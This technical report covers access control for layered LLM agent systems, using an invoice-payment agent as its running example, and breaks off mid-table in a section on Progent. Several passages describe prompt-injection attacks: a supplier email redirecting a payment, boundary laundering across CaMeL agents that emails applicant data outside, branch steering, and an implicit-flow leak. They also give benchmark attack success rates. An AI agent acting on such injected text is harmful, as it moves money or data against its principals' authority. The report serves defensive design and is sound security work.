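# Access control for layered LLM agent systems: agent identity and the placement of policy decisions

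## How an LLM agent system is layered, and the basics of access control

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may use which resource, for which operation and under what conditions. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, has other software carry it out, and reads the result before choosing the next action. Agents read mailboxes, query databases and move money, using credentials that belong to the people and companies they work for. Access control for agents keeps those actions within the limits the credentials' owners have set.

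Permissions were easier to set for older software because a programmer fixed the sequence of operations in advance, and an administrator could work out from it which permissions the program needed. With an agent, the user states a goal and the model chooses the operations as it works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two paths to the same goal may therefore access different resources, so permission for one path does not necessarily cover the other, and completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority.

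### The agent loop and its three layers

In the agent loop, a host program gives the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a description and a format for its arguments. The model produces text. If the text is a structured call (a tool's name and its arguments), the host executes the call, adds the result to the model's context, and runs the model again. Nothing outside the model changes until the host executes a call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats each tool invocation, whether it reads or writes, as the unit for authorization decisions. It also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol for discovering and calling tools.

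Three layers take part in the loop, and each offers a different view of the same action.

| Layer | What it holds | What is visible there | What can change there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | The model, its context (instructions, documents, memory) and the loop | The goal, and all the text the model has read | The plan and the next proposed call |
| Tool integration | Tool definitions, adapters, gateways, protocols such as MCP | The tool's name, the arguments, the caller's token, the result | Whether a call goes out, with which arguments, and how much of the result comes back |
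| Runtime | Processes, operating system, network, stored credentials | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Which files, hosts and credentials a process can reach at all |

No single layer in the table has all the information. To the operating system, an encrypted connection to a bank looks the same whatever payment it carries. A gateway in the tool integration layer can read the amount and the account number, but not the email paragraph the model copied them from, unless the system has been built to pass that paragraph along.

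The three layers used here are a working choice, and others divide the system differently. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, separates perceiving, reasoning and acting, and holds that conventional security is largely enough for perceiving and acting, while reasoning needs its own defences. Surapani and colleagues divide the system by authority instead of machinery, into human user, operator, orchestrating agent, sub-agents and tool endpoints. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) has five levels of permission, from broadest to narrowest: platform, tool, function, parameter and execution context. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) makes user and access management a separate layer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) is closest to the approach here. It traces the extra attack surface of agents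 to reliance on model output for planning, calls to external tools, and access to environments that contain user data. This report uses three layers because an operator can install a check in each, and each check has different facts available to it. Identity is not a separate layer because all three need it.

### An invoice agent

Maria works in a company's accounts department and may pay supplier invoices up to 5,000 euros. She uses an invoice agent, which reads the department's mailbox, matches invoices to orders, and may pay up to 2,000 euros on her behalf. The invoice agent passes invoice 4711, for 1,200 euros, to a payment sub-agent whose only job is to place transfers with the bank. The mailbox also contains an email from the supplier with a request for payment to a new bank account.

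Zhou and Zhang define terms for the parts of this arrangement. Maria's *authority* is everything she is allowed to access and bring about. A *permission* is one allowed operation within it. Her *grant* to the agent is the part of her authority that she delegates for the task under stated conditions, here the ceiling of 2,000 euros. Company policy limits the grant in turn. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive action. For example, the agent might prepare the payment of a 2,600-euro invoice, but Maria would have to confirm it. Having a transfer tool on its list lets the agent call the tool but doesn't determine whether it is permitted to do so. Maria, the company, the two agents and the bank's payment service are all *principals*, meaning entities whose authority can be represented, limited and audited.

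### Who is asking, and who decides

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorization decides whether that principal may perform a particular action. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) already define the two separately in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and their definition of authentication covers a person "or other agent external to the protection system". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, rightly treats authentication as a prerequisite for access control, but authentication alone is not sufficient. After a payment sub-agent proves its identity, the system must still decide whether it may pay invoice 4711.

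*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards institute NIST as SP 800-162, allows the requester to be a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service. It also says that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to perform it. A log entry that names the invoice agent must therefore also name Maria.

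An access decision involves four kinds of component. A *policy enforcement point* intercepts an action, requests a decision and carries it out; in the example, this is the gateway in front of the bank tool. A *policy decision point* evaluates the request against the policy and returns the answer. *Policy information points* supply the facts it needs; in the example, these are the staff directory with Maria's limit, the register of agents, and the supplier database with its bank accounts. People write, test and store the policies at the *policy administration point*, where the finance department enters the figure of 2,000 euros.

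The NIST guide and OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard language for access policies, both define all four terms. OASIS credits the terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" to earlier joint work by the Internet Engineering Task Force and the Distributed Management Task Force, though readers often take XACML as the source of all four.

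A decision in XACML can be Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy covers the request) or Indeterminate (the decision point could not reach a decision). If the supplier database is down, for example, the decision point cannot confirm the account for invoice 4711 and returns Indeterminate. The enforcement point needs a rule for this case. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, access requires a positive reason, so the gateway refuses the request.

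Policies are commonly role-based or attribute-based. A role-based rule, as Hu and colleagues describe it, assigns permissions to a role and gives them to any requester who holds that role. For example, accounts clerks may pay invoices. When a request arrives, an attribute-based rule evaluates properties of the requester, the object and the circumstances. For example, an agent whose owner is an active clerk may pay an invoice of at most 2,000 euros to the account on the supplier's record.

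### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out run through nearly all the work on agents.

Least privilege means every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The invoice agent therefore has a ceiling of 2,000 euros rather than Maria's 5,000, and the payment sub-agent should be able to pay one invoice but not read the mailbox. The principle limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

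It is hard to determine which privileges an agent's task requires because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, an agent can choose among plans with different needs. Suppose invoice 4711 arrives as a scan. The agent can extract the figures on the company's own machine or send the scan to a hosted service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose a supplier's data to a third party. The smallest sufficient set of privileges depends on the plan, but Maria grants the privileges before the agent has a plan.

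Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also conclude that designers should be skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result must be updated whenever authority changes. If the finance department cuts the agent's ceiling to 1,000 euros at noon, a "permit" for 1,200 euros stored at eleven o'clock is no longer correct.

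A good gateway alone does not achieve complete mediation. If the payment sub-agent's process can read the bank key from a configuration file and open its own connection to the bank, it can bypass the gateway. Agents create more such routes because a single action may affect several tools, other agents and outside services, and checking the first call gives little assurance about the rest.

### The confused deputy

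In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was in a directory named SYSX and kept usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it a licence to write in that directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing file was also in SYSX, and one user learned its name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

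It is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. The code that wrote the output was correct when its author wrote it. Refusing all file names in SYSX would have blocked some users with legitimate business there, and refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, including any added later. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority both from the user who ran it and from its licence, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

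Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply one for it.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with authority from Maria and the company, and it reads text from anyone who can send an email. *Prompt injection* is text in the data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The sentence about the new bank account could be an example. Surapani and colleagues note that an inbox is both a resource that the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

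Suppose the model complies and proposes to pay 1,200 euros to the new account. The agent's token is genuine, the agent is active and may use the transfer tool, the amount is under 2,000 euros, and invoice 4711 is due. These checks all pass because they concern the deputy, which is in good standing. But the request to use that account came from whoever wrote the email, who has no authority over the company's money and is using Maria's. This is why Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of machine learning. A model that follows such text less often is useful, but the loss occurs at a payment, and an authorization check can refuse the payment even when the model has followed the text.

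Choosing the right authority is harder for the agent than for the compiler. The compiler's author knew whose authority each file write was supposed to use, but a model receives Maria's instruction and the supplier's sentence in one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

Hardy's remedy still partly applies. If the transfer tool accepts only an invoice number and takes the account from the supplier's record, injected text cannot supply a different account, though it might still induce the agent to pay the wrong invoice. The company cannot ignore the email, because suppliers do change banks. Under Zhou and Zhang's distinction, information may influence a decision without granting authority. The email is therefore a good reason for someone to telephone the supplier, but it does not authorize the change of account.

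Surapani and colleagues make the same point with two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from. The payment to the new account looks valid based on the first graph alone, so the decision at the tool invocation has to be based on both.

### One payment through three layers

In the honest case, the payment goes to the account on file. Maria tells the invoice agent to settle the invoices due this week. The model reads invoice 4711, matches it to an order, and proposes handing it to the payment sub-agent, which proposes a transfer of 1,200 euros to the supplier's registered account. So far everything has happened in the reasoning layer, where the question is whether the proposed action belongs to the task Maria set and whether the content behind it came from a source entitled to prompt it.

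The call then reaches the gateway in the tool integration layer. The gateway passes the request to the decision point, which determines whether this principal, acting for Maria, may make this call with these arguments now. The decision point looks up Maria's status and limit, the agent's grant, the part of that grant the sub-agent has received, and the supplier's account. The request is consistent with all of them, so the decision point returns Permit and the gateway releases the call.

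In the runtime layer, a process now has to use the bank credential and open a connection. This layer must check that the process is the one the decision applied to, and that it may use this credential to reach this host. The operating system lets only the sub-agent's process use the credential, and a network rule allows connections to the bank's address. The bank makes the transfer and returns a confirmation, which enters the model's context as more text from outside.

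If the same call uses the account from the email instead, nothing in the runtime layer reveals the change, because the process, credential and host are the same. The gateway stops the payment if its policy compares accounts, but not if it checks only amounts. A check in the reasoning layer could also catch it, but only if somebody has tracked where the account number came from.

A company that wants to deploy such an agent therefore has to decide what its controls should cover in each layer, so that every route to the bank is checked. It has to establish who is acting, even though the mail system, the gateway and the operating system may each list the same agent under a different name. It also has to choose where to make the decision to pay, and whether to make it when Maria grants permission, at the tool call, or just before the money moves.

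## Controls on the reasoning layer

The simplest way to keep the invoice agent from paying the account in the email is to add a line to its standing instructions telling it never to pay an account number that arrives by email. The line would probably help, but it is not an access control, which would refuse the payment whatever the model proposed. The line enters the model's context as text, alongside the supplier's email, so whether the payment goes ahead depends on how the model responds to the two together.

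Developers have made models better at resisting such emails. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training models to rank privileged instructions above other text from treating the input, for example by filtering out suspected instructions or marking untrusted passages. Both generally rely on learned behaviour and so give no hard guarantee. According to the paper, large-scale red teaming, in which attackers adapt their text to the target, has had some success against every frontier model it covered. None of the 949 attacks in the paper's own tests succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even without a further defence, but those attacks came from a fixed benchmark.

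The alternative is to limit what the injected text can achieve. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes an architecture in which an injected instruction fails if it needs authority that the chain of principals lacks, however persuasive the text is. This would stop an email that asked the invoice agent to transfer 50,000 euros, but not the payment of 1,200 euros to the new account, which is under the agent's ceiling. To refuse that payment, the system has to track where the account number came from.

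### Evidence and authority

Zhou and Zhang hold that how much a source may influence a decision depends on its role in that decision. In their example, a user permits an agent to send a summary to a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory only helps the agent identify the recipient the user has already authorized. Copying in Bob would require a wider permission.

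Maria's grant leaves the same gap for a directory to fill, since it covers paying the supplier of invoice 4711 but doesn't specify the account number. The number may come from the supplier register, which the company maintains for that purpose. Nothing in the email may override that entry.

Restricting the form of an answer does not change this. Suppose the system takes only a yes or no from the email, on whether the supplier's account has changed. One bit leaves no room for an injected instruction, but it could be enough to redirect the payment. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking whether a draft has approval for external release, where the answer is just as short and the person giving it must still be entitled to do so. A company can assign such a role in advance, for example by letting an agent follow a manager's task list within a bounded set of actions, but nobody has assigned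 one to suppliers' emails.

Software can apply these distinctions only if it tracks the origin of each value as the agent works. CaMeL and Fides, the two systems that most later work builds on or uses for comparison, both do this with *information-flow control*, a technique from the 1970s. It labels data and computes a label for anything a program derives from that data.

### CaMeL, step by step

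Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans without reading untrusted content, and a second model, which has no tools, reads that content. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together.

Suppose Maria asks the agent to pay invoice 4711 and to use the payment reference printed on it. The planning model, called the privileged model, sees her request and the tool descriptions but none of the data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

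```
order     = find_order(invoice="4711")
account   = registered_account(order.supplier)
invoice   = read_invoice("4711")
reference = ask_quarantined("Extract the payment reference", invoice)
pay(account, order.amount, reference)
```

An interpreter then runs the program, and only the interpreter calls tools. At the fourth line, it passes the invoice to the quarantined model, which returns a value. If the invoice contains the sentence about a new bank account, that sentence never reaches the privileged model and no line of the program acts on it, so the worst result is a wrong payment reference.

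While the program runs, every value carries tags that CaMeL calls capabilities. (Hardy uses the word differently, for references that confer a right.) One tag records the value's sources, and another records who may read it. In the example, the account's sources are the order system and the supplier register, and the reference's source is the invoice.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny with a reason. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules suits the invoice agent. It allows a transfer only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. The call in the last line passes because both values come from the company's own records. The rule does not restrict the reference, which may therefore come from untrusted data.

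The policy check is necessary because separating the two models does not protect the data. Invoices usually include an account number, so the privileged model might well write a program that extracts the number and pays that account. No injected text has altered the program, but the money still goes to whoever wrote the invoice. The policy blocks the payment because the account number came from the invoice. The same rule also blocks an amount read from the invoice, so a company that buys without written orders would need a person to confirm each amount.

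Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent, and its guarantee doesn't hold when one agent calls another. Suppose the invoice agent and the payment sub-agent both run CaMeL, and the invoice agent's program inserts text from the email into its message to the sub-agent. The sub-agent treats that message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the email's words as trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents' programs stayed the same, but the third's gained a line that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

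The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two fields. The message field holds trusted instructions, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The second field carries values from tools, which the receiving planner cannot read. The payment sub-agent's planner, for example, could pass a variable called "reference" to the bank without reading its value.

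### Labels in Fides

Fides, from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the last result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label is, in its richer form, the set of people who may read the data. If the agent computes *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is the join of the other two:

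ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of the two sets of permitted readers. If the buyer, an auditor and Maria may read an order, and the buyer, the supplier and Maria may read an invoice, only the buyer and Maria may read a summary of both. Information cannot be tracked precisely through a language model, so Fides labels the model's output with the join of all the labels in its context.

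Fides checks these labels just before a tool call. For a consequential call, such as a payment, both the decision to make the call and its arguments must be trusted, though a policy can exempt an argument such as the text of a message. For a call that sends data out, every recipient must be a permitted reader of that data. The second check limits what a prompt injection can leak but does not by itself prevent the injection.

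The first check would soon block an ordinary agent's work, because reading one email would make its whole context untrusted and every later payment would fail. Fides therefore stores a tool's result in a variable whenever the result has a stricter label than the context, and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can also open the variable, but this makes the context untrusted from then on.

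The planner can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a type, such as yes or no. The label then records the type, and a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data because it carries only one bit. Zhou and Zhang's objection applies here. Such an answer can reasonably settle whether an email contains an invoice, but not whether the supplier's account has changed. Costa and colleagues left this option out of their experiments.

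Accepting such an answer is a form of *endorsement*, which means letting lower-integrity data influence a protected decision. A clerk who calls the supplier on a known number and confirms the new account endorses it by entering it in the register. *Declassification* is the corresponding exception for confidentiality, an authorized release of data to someone the label excludes. An example is sending a supplier's payment history to an outside consultant.

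*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends Fides with Prudentia, an agent that can ask its user for an endorsement. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. That single decision carries more risk, because a user who overlooks one bad sentence in the email endorses it too. Prudentia does not offer declassification in the same way, because whether releasing data is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The user approves each of those calls instead.

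### AgentDojo and the experimental results

Most of the measurements come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. Each environment also has a set of attacker goals, which the tester plants as instructions in emails, files or other data the agent will read. A security test pairs one task with one attacker goal from the same environment, and software checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the goal.

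Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against an attacker who knows which tools the agent has, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows their count of successful injections after manual review and the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
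| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Fides with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stop the attacks, including for the ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables lets the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise block. With o1, an early reasoning model, Fides completed 16% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same checks. Many of the failures on banking tasks were intended, because those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

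The reported zeros mean that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own scoring gave three successful attacks against Fides with checks and 20 against the ordinary agent with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected these and discounted them, in some cases because the policy had blocked the call and in others because the policy allowed the action, such as a Slack message without a link. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of future attacks.

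According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was substantially more secure in evaluations on AgentDojo than filtering tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a larger drop on the banking tasks, where turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number it completed. Their own agent runs on an interpreter with machine-checked security theorems. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

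In the newest study, from October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among sub-agents and tested five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering. The average without CaMeL depends mostly on older models. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, but in only 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had almost nothing to prevent with the strongest models. The researchers configured no policies, so the results test the separation of planning from data but not the check at each tool call. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this study and the original CaMeL.

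On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the same team found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the second model also roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. In Fides, each question to the quarantined model adds a turn.

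Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons overstate how much utility a defended agent loses. In practice, an undefended agent asks a person before it does anything consequential, but benchmarks let it act without asking and give the defended agent no human help. They instead count how often each agent would need a person. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without human help and reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. The count assumes that the person would approve each call in a task that ends well. It is still a better measure for a company like Maria's, where somebody already confirms the larger payments.

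### Choosing a plan within the grant

Because plans for the same request can need different permissions, Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. Let *g* be the goal, Π_q(g) the candidate plans that reach quality *q*, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and *G* the permissions available under the current grant. The planner looks for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

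Suppose the goal is to check invoice 4711, and the required quality is catching a wrong amount or a wrong account. In a local plan, the agent reads the invoice, its order and one supplier record, and compares them on the company's own machine. In a hosted plan, the agent sends all the supplier records to an outside analysis service, which matches the invoice against them. Maria's grant allows the agent to read the three documents but does not cover disclosure to another company, so only the local plan's permissions fall within *G*.

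Trimming a plan's permissions after the agent has chosen the plan would not reveal this. The hosted plan needs every supplier record, so if the agent presents only that plan, Maria sees a request for broad access that appears necessary for the task.

Suppose invoice 4711 is a poor scan that the local software cannot read. The local plan no longer reaches quality *q*, and no plan satisfies the condition. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system then propose a limited change to the grant, negotiate a reduced result or ask the user for clarification. Here the agent could ask permission to send out this one scan. They also suggest authorizing some exploration first, because an agent may have to open the invoice before it can tell what a plan will require. Sometimes no plan is clearly the least intrusive, for instance when one reads sensitive data locally and the other sends less sensitive data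 outside. The planner should then present both plans with their drawbacks.

Prudentia implements part of this by adding each tool's policy to the tool's description, so that the planner can avoid calls that would fail. This helps the agent finish its work, but a model can disregard a tool description just as it can disregard a standing instruction, so the check at the call has to remain. The calculation also relies on an accurate A(π). If an update makes the local matching software send data to its vendor, the local plan discloses data and the planner cannot detect this.

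### Wrong labels, lost tasks and unseen actions

Suppose a clerk copied the new account number from the email into the supplier register last week without phoning anyone to confirm it. The number is now labelled as trusted, so both CaMeL and Fides would allow the payment. Costa and colleagues assume that labels come with the data or that the system can infer them. For example, they infer an email's permitted readers from its addresses, although someone may have shared it more widely. A system could also relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but Costa and colleagues warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee.

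Even when data is labelled correctly, a program can derive values from it that don't carry its label. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL that works roughly as follows. A program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A later line can then send an email that depends on the variable. Fides does not guarantee protection against such indirect flows. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee impractical because it would rule out most outgoing calls once an agent had read anything confidential.

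Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a legitimate program runs. If the invoice agent's program pays only when the invoice matches the order, a supplier can prevent its own payment by sending a wrong figure, which does little harm. But a branch that updated the register whenever an email announced a new account would let the email's author change the register. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer's screen, calls this *branch steering* and reports that vulnerabilities remained even after further defences. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of their performance with larger commercial models.

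Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's task failures occur because it writes its program before it sees the data. If the supplier's email mentions a credit note, an ordinary agent can look it up and deduct it, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already has a branch for credit notes. In several runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The parent's program used the wrong data because its planner had not written a check for this. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that includes longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. Strictly separating instructions from data is likely to reduce task completion more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo.

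CaMeL's interpreter and the Fides loop can check only the calls that pass through them, and both systems treat the tools as trustworthy. If the program that opens invoice 4711 runs code hidden in the file, or the payment sub-agent's process bypasses the gateway, no policy runs because no labelled value reaches the interpreter. The company needs a control at the tool or on the machine to stop a payment made this way.

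## Controls on tool calls

When the payment sub-agent is ready to pay invoice 4711, its model produces a structured call with a tool name and typed arguments. With the account number shortened, the call might look like this:

```
{ "name": "transfer",
  "arguments": { "invoice": "4711", "amount": 1200, "account": "A-100" } }
```

A-100 is the supplier's registered account. If the model has followed the email, the call instead contains A-999, the account the email asks for. Software can check either call against a rule, and the same call always gets the same result, however persuasive the email was. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) put their checks at this point for that reason, and because they hold that all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through tool calls.

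### The route from the model to the bank

An adapter in the host program receives the call first. It checks the call against the tool's schema, which defines the arguments and their types, and rejects a call with no amount or with text in place of a number. The host can also refuse calls to tools that the task doesn't need. It has the whole conversation, so if it has tracked where the account number came from, as CaMeL and Fides do, it can attach that origin to the request. Later components receive only what the host passes on.

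The gateway receives the tool's name, the arguments and the caller's access token. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, the tool's name is also sent in an HTTP header, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post notes that gateways can authorize on it directly. The name is enough to enforce a rule that bars an agent from the transfer tool, but a rule about payments also needs the amount and the account. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server choose arguments to be copied into headers, but advises against this for sensitive ones because network intermediaries can read them. A gateway in front of a bank will therefore usually have to read the request body to get these details.

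Next, a tool server translates the call into a request to the bank. MCP requires servers to validate inputs, apply access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs, but the developer decides what the access controls check. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) cites a study of 116 official MCP servers in which 92% of the tools were bare wrappers around an existing web interface. Dunkel has an interest in this figure because he proposes a replacement for such servers, but a company still should not expect a wrapper to match invoices to orders.

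The bank can check that the credential is valid and that the payment is within any limit set on the credential. It has no record of Maria's grant, the order or the email. But if the bank caps this credential at 2,000 euros per transfer, the cap also applies to a call that bypasses the gateway.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions before execution, lists four places to intercept tool calls: a protocol gateway, a library inside the agent's program, a monitor in the operating system's kernel, and a hook supplied by the agent's vendor. A company can use more than one. The library has the most context but runs inside the program it is meant to restrict. The gateway is separate from the agent but covers only the calls that pass through it.

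According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, GitHub combines several measures for its own agents. GitHub's MCP server is read-only, a gateway allow-list determines which tools an agent can see, and write operations go through a separate job with its own permissions. In Maria's company, the equivalent would be giving the transfer tool only to the payment sub-agent, which cannot read the mailbox.

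### What MCP requires

MCP's authorization rules determine whether a client may use a server, not whether a payment is allowed. The current version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dates from 28 July and makes authorization optional. HTTP servers that support authorization should follow it. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from their environment.

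The HTTP rules use OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. For the invoice agent, the exchange would run as follows.

1. The agent's client calls the bank tool's server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to a document that identifies its authorization server. It should also list the *scopes*, or named permissions, that the client needs.
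2. The client opens the authorization server's page in Maria's browser. Its request names the tool server for which it wants a token.
3. Maria consents, and the authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser. If the reply names its issuer, the client must compare that name with the one it recorded earlier. This prevents a malicious authorization server from collecting a code that an honest one issued.
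4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, proving that it started the exchange, and includes the token in every HTTP request.
5. The tool server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.

Without the last check, a token for the mail server could also be used to call the bank tool. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server must not pass the client's token to the service behind it. To call the bank's service, the tool server needs a separate token, which it might get through a token exchange.

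If a token lacks a scope that an operation requires, the server should reply with the required scopes. The client can then request a token that covers both its old scopes and the new ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. This flow only adds scopes, so an agent that needed payment access for one invoice keeps that access while it does other work, at least until the token expires.

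A server may derive the required scopes from a call's arguments, so the bank tool could require an extra scope for payments above 2,000 euros. But MCP leaves implementers to decide what each scope permits, how the authorization server makes its decisions, and which arguments are acceptable. An ordinary "payments" scope would allow transfers to both A-100 and A-999. MCP recommends, but does not require, that clients ask the user before sensitive operations and show the arguments before sending a call.

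Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in the July revision and finds that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. They clarify which authorization server a client is dealing with and which credentials belong to that server, so a company that adopts all six still has to write its own rule for payments.

### A rule for the 1,200-euro payment

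In plain language, the rule could be:

```
ALLOW transfer(invoice, amount, account) IF
  1. the caller is the payment sub-agent, acting for a clerk
     through the invoice agent
  2. the clerk is active, and the clerk's grant covers the amount
  3. the invoice is due, unpaid, and matches an order for this amount
  4. the account is the supplier's account in the supplier register
OTHERWISE DENY
```

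The decision point evaluates the two versions of the call as follows.

| Condition | Source of the facts | Payment to A-100 | Payment to A-999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Caller | Access token, register of agents | True | True |
| 2. Clerk and grant | Staff directory, Maria's grant of 2,000 euros | True | True |
| 3. Invoice | Order system | True | True |
| 4. Account | Supplier register | True | False |
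| Decision | | Allow | Deny |

Only the fourth condition distinguishes the two calls. It does not detect the injection, and it would block a mistyped account number in the same way. It works only if the register is correct.

The word "unpaid" in the third condition is meant to prevent duplicate payments. The connection may break after the bank has made the transfer but before the confirmation arrives. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client then has to issue the call again as a new request with a new identifier, so the tool server cannot recognize the repeat by its identifier. The rule blocks the second payment only if the company marks the invoice as pending before it releases the first payment.

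### Progent

Shi and colleagues designed Progent for agents whose tasks vary too much for one fixed policy. A language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent works, and ordinary software enforces it. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. The conditions can be fixed values, wildcards or text patterns. If a call matches no rule, Progent blocks it and returns an error so that the agent can try something else.

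Letting a model revise the policy creates an obvious risk, since the model reads the same emails as the agent. Progent therefore passes each proposed revision to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If Allowed(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, the change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P).

Progent narrows an agent's permissions automatically but requires approval to expand them. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

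| What the agent has learned | Proposed policy | Solver's result | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | Search for that one email | None (first policy) | The policy takes effect |
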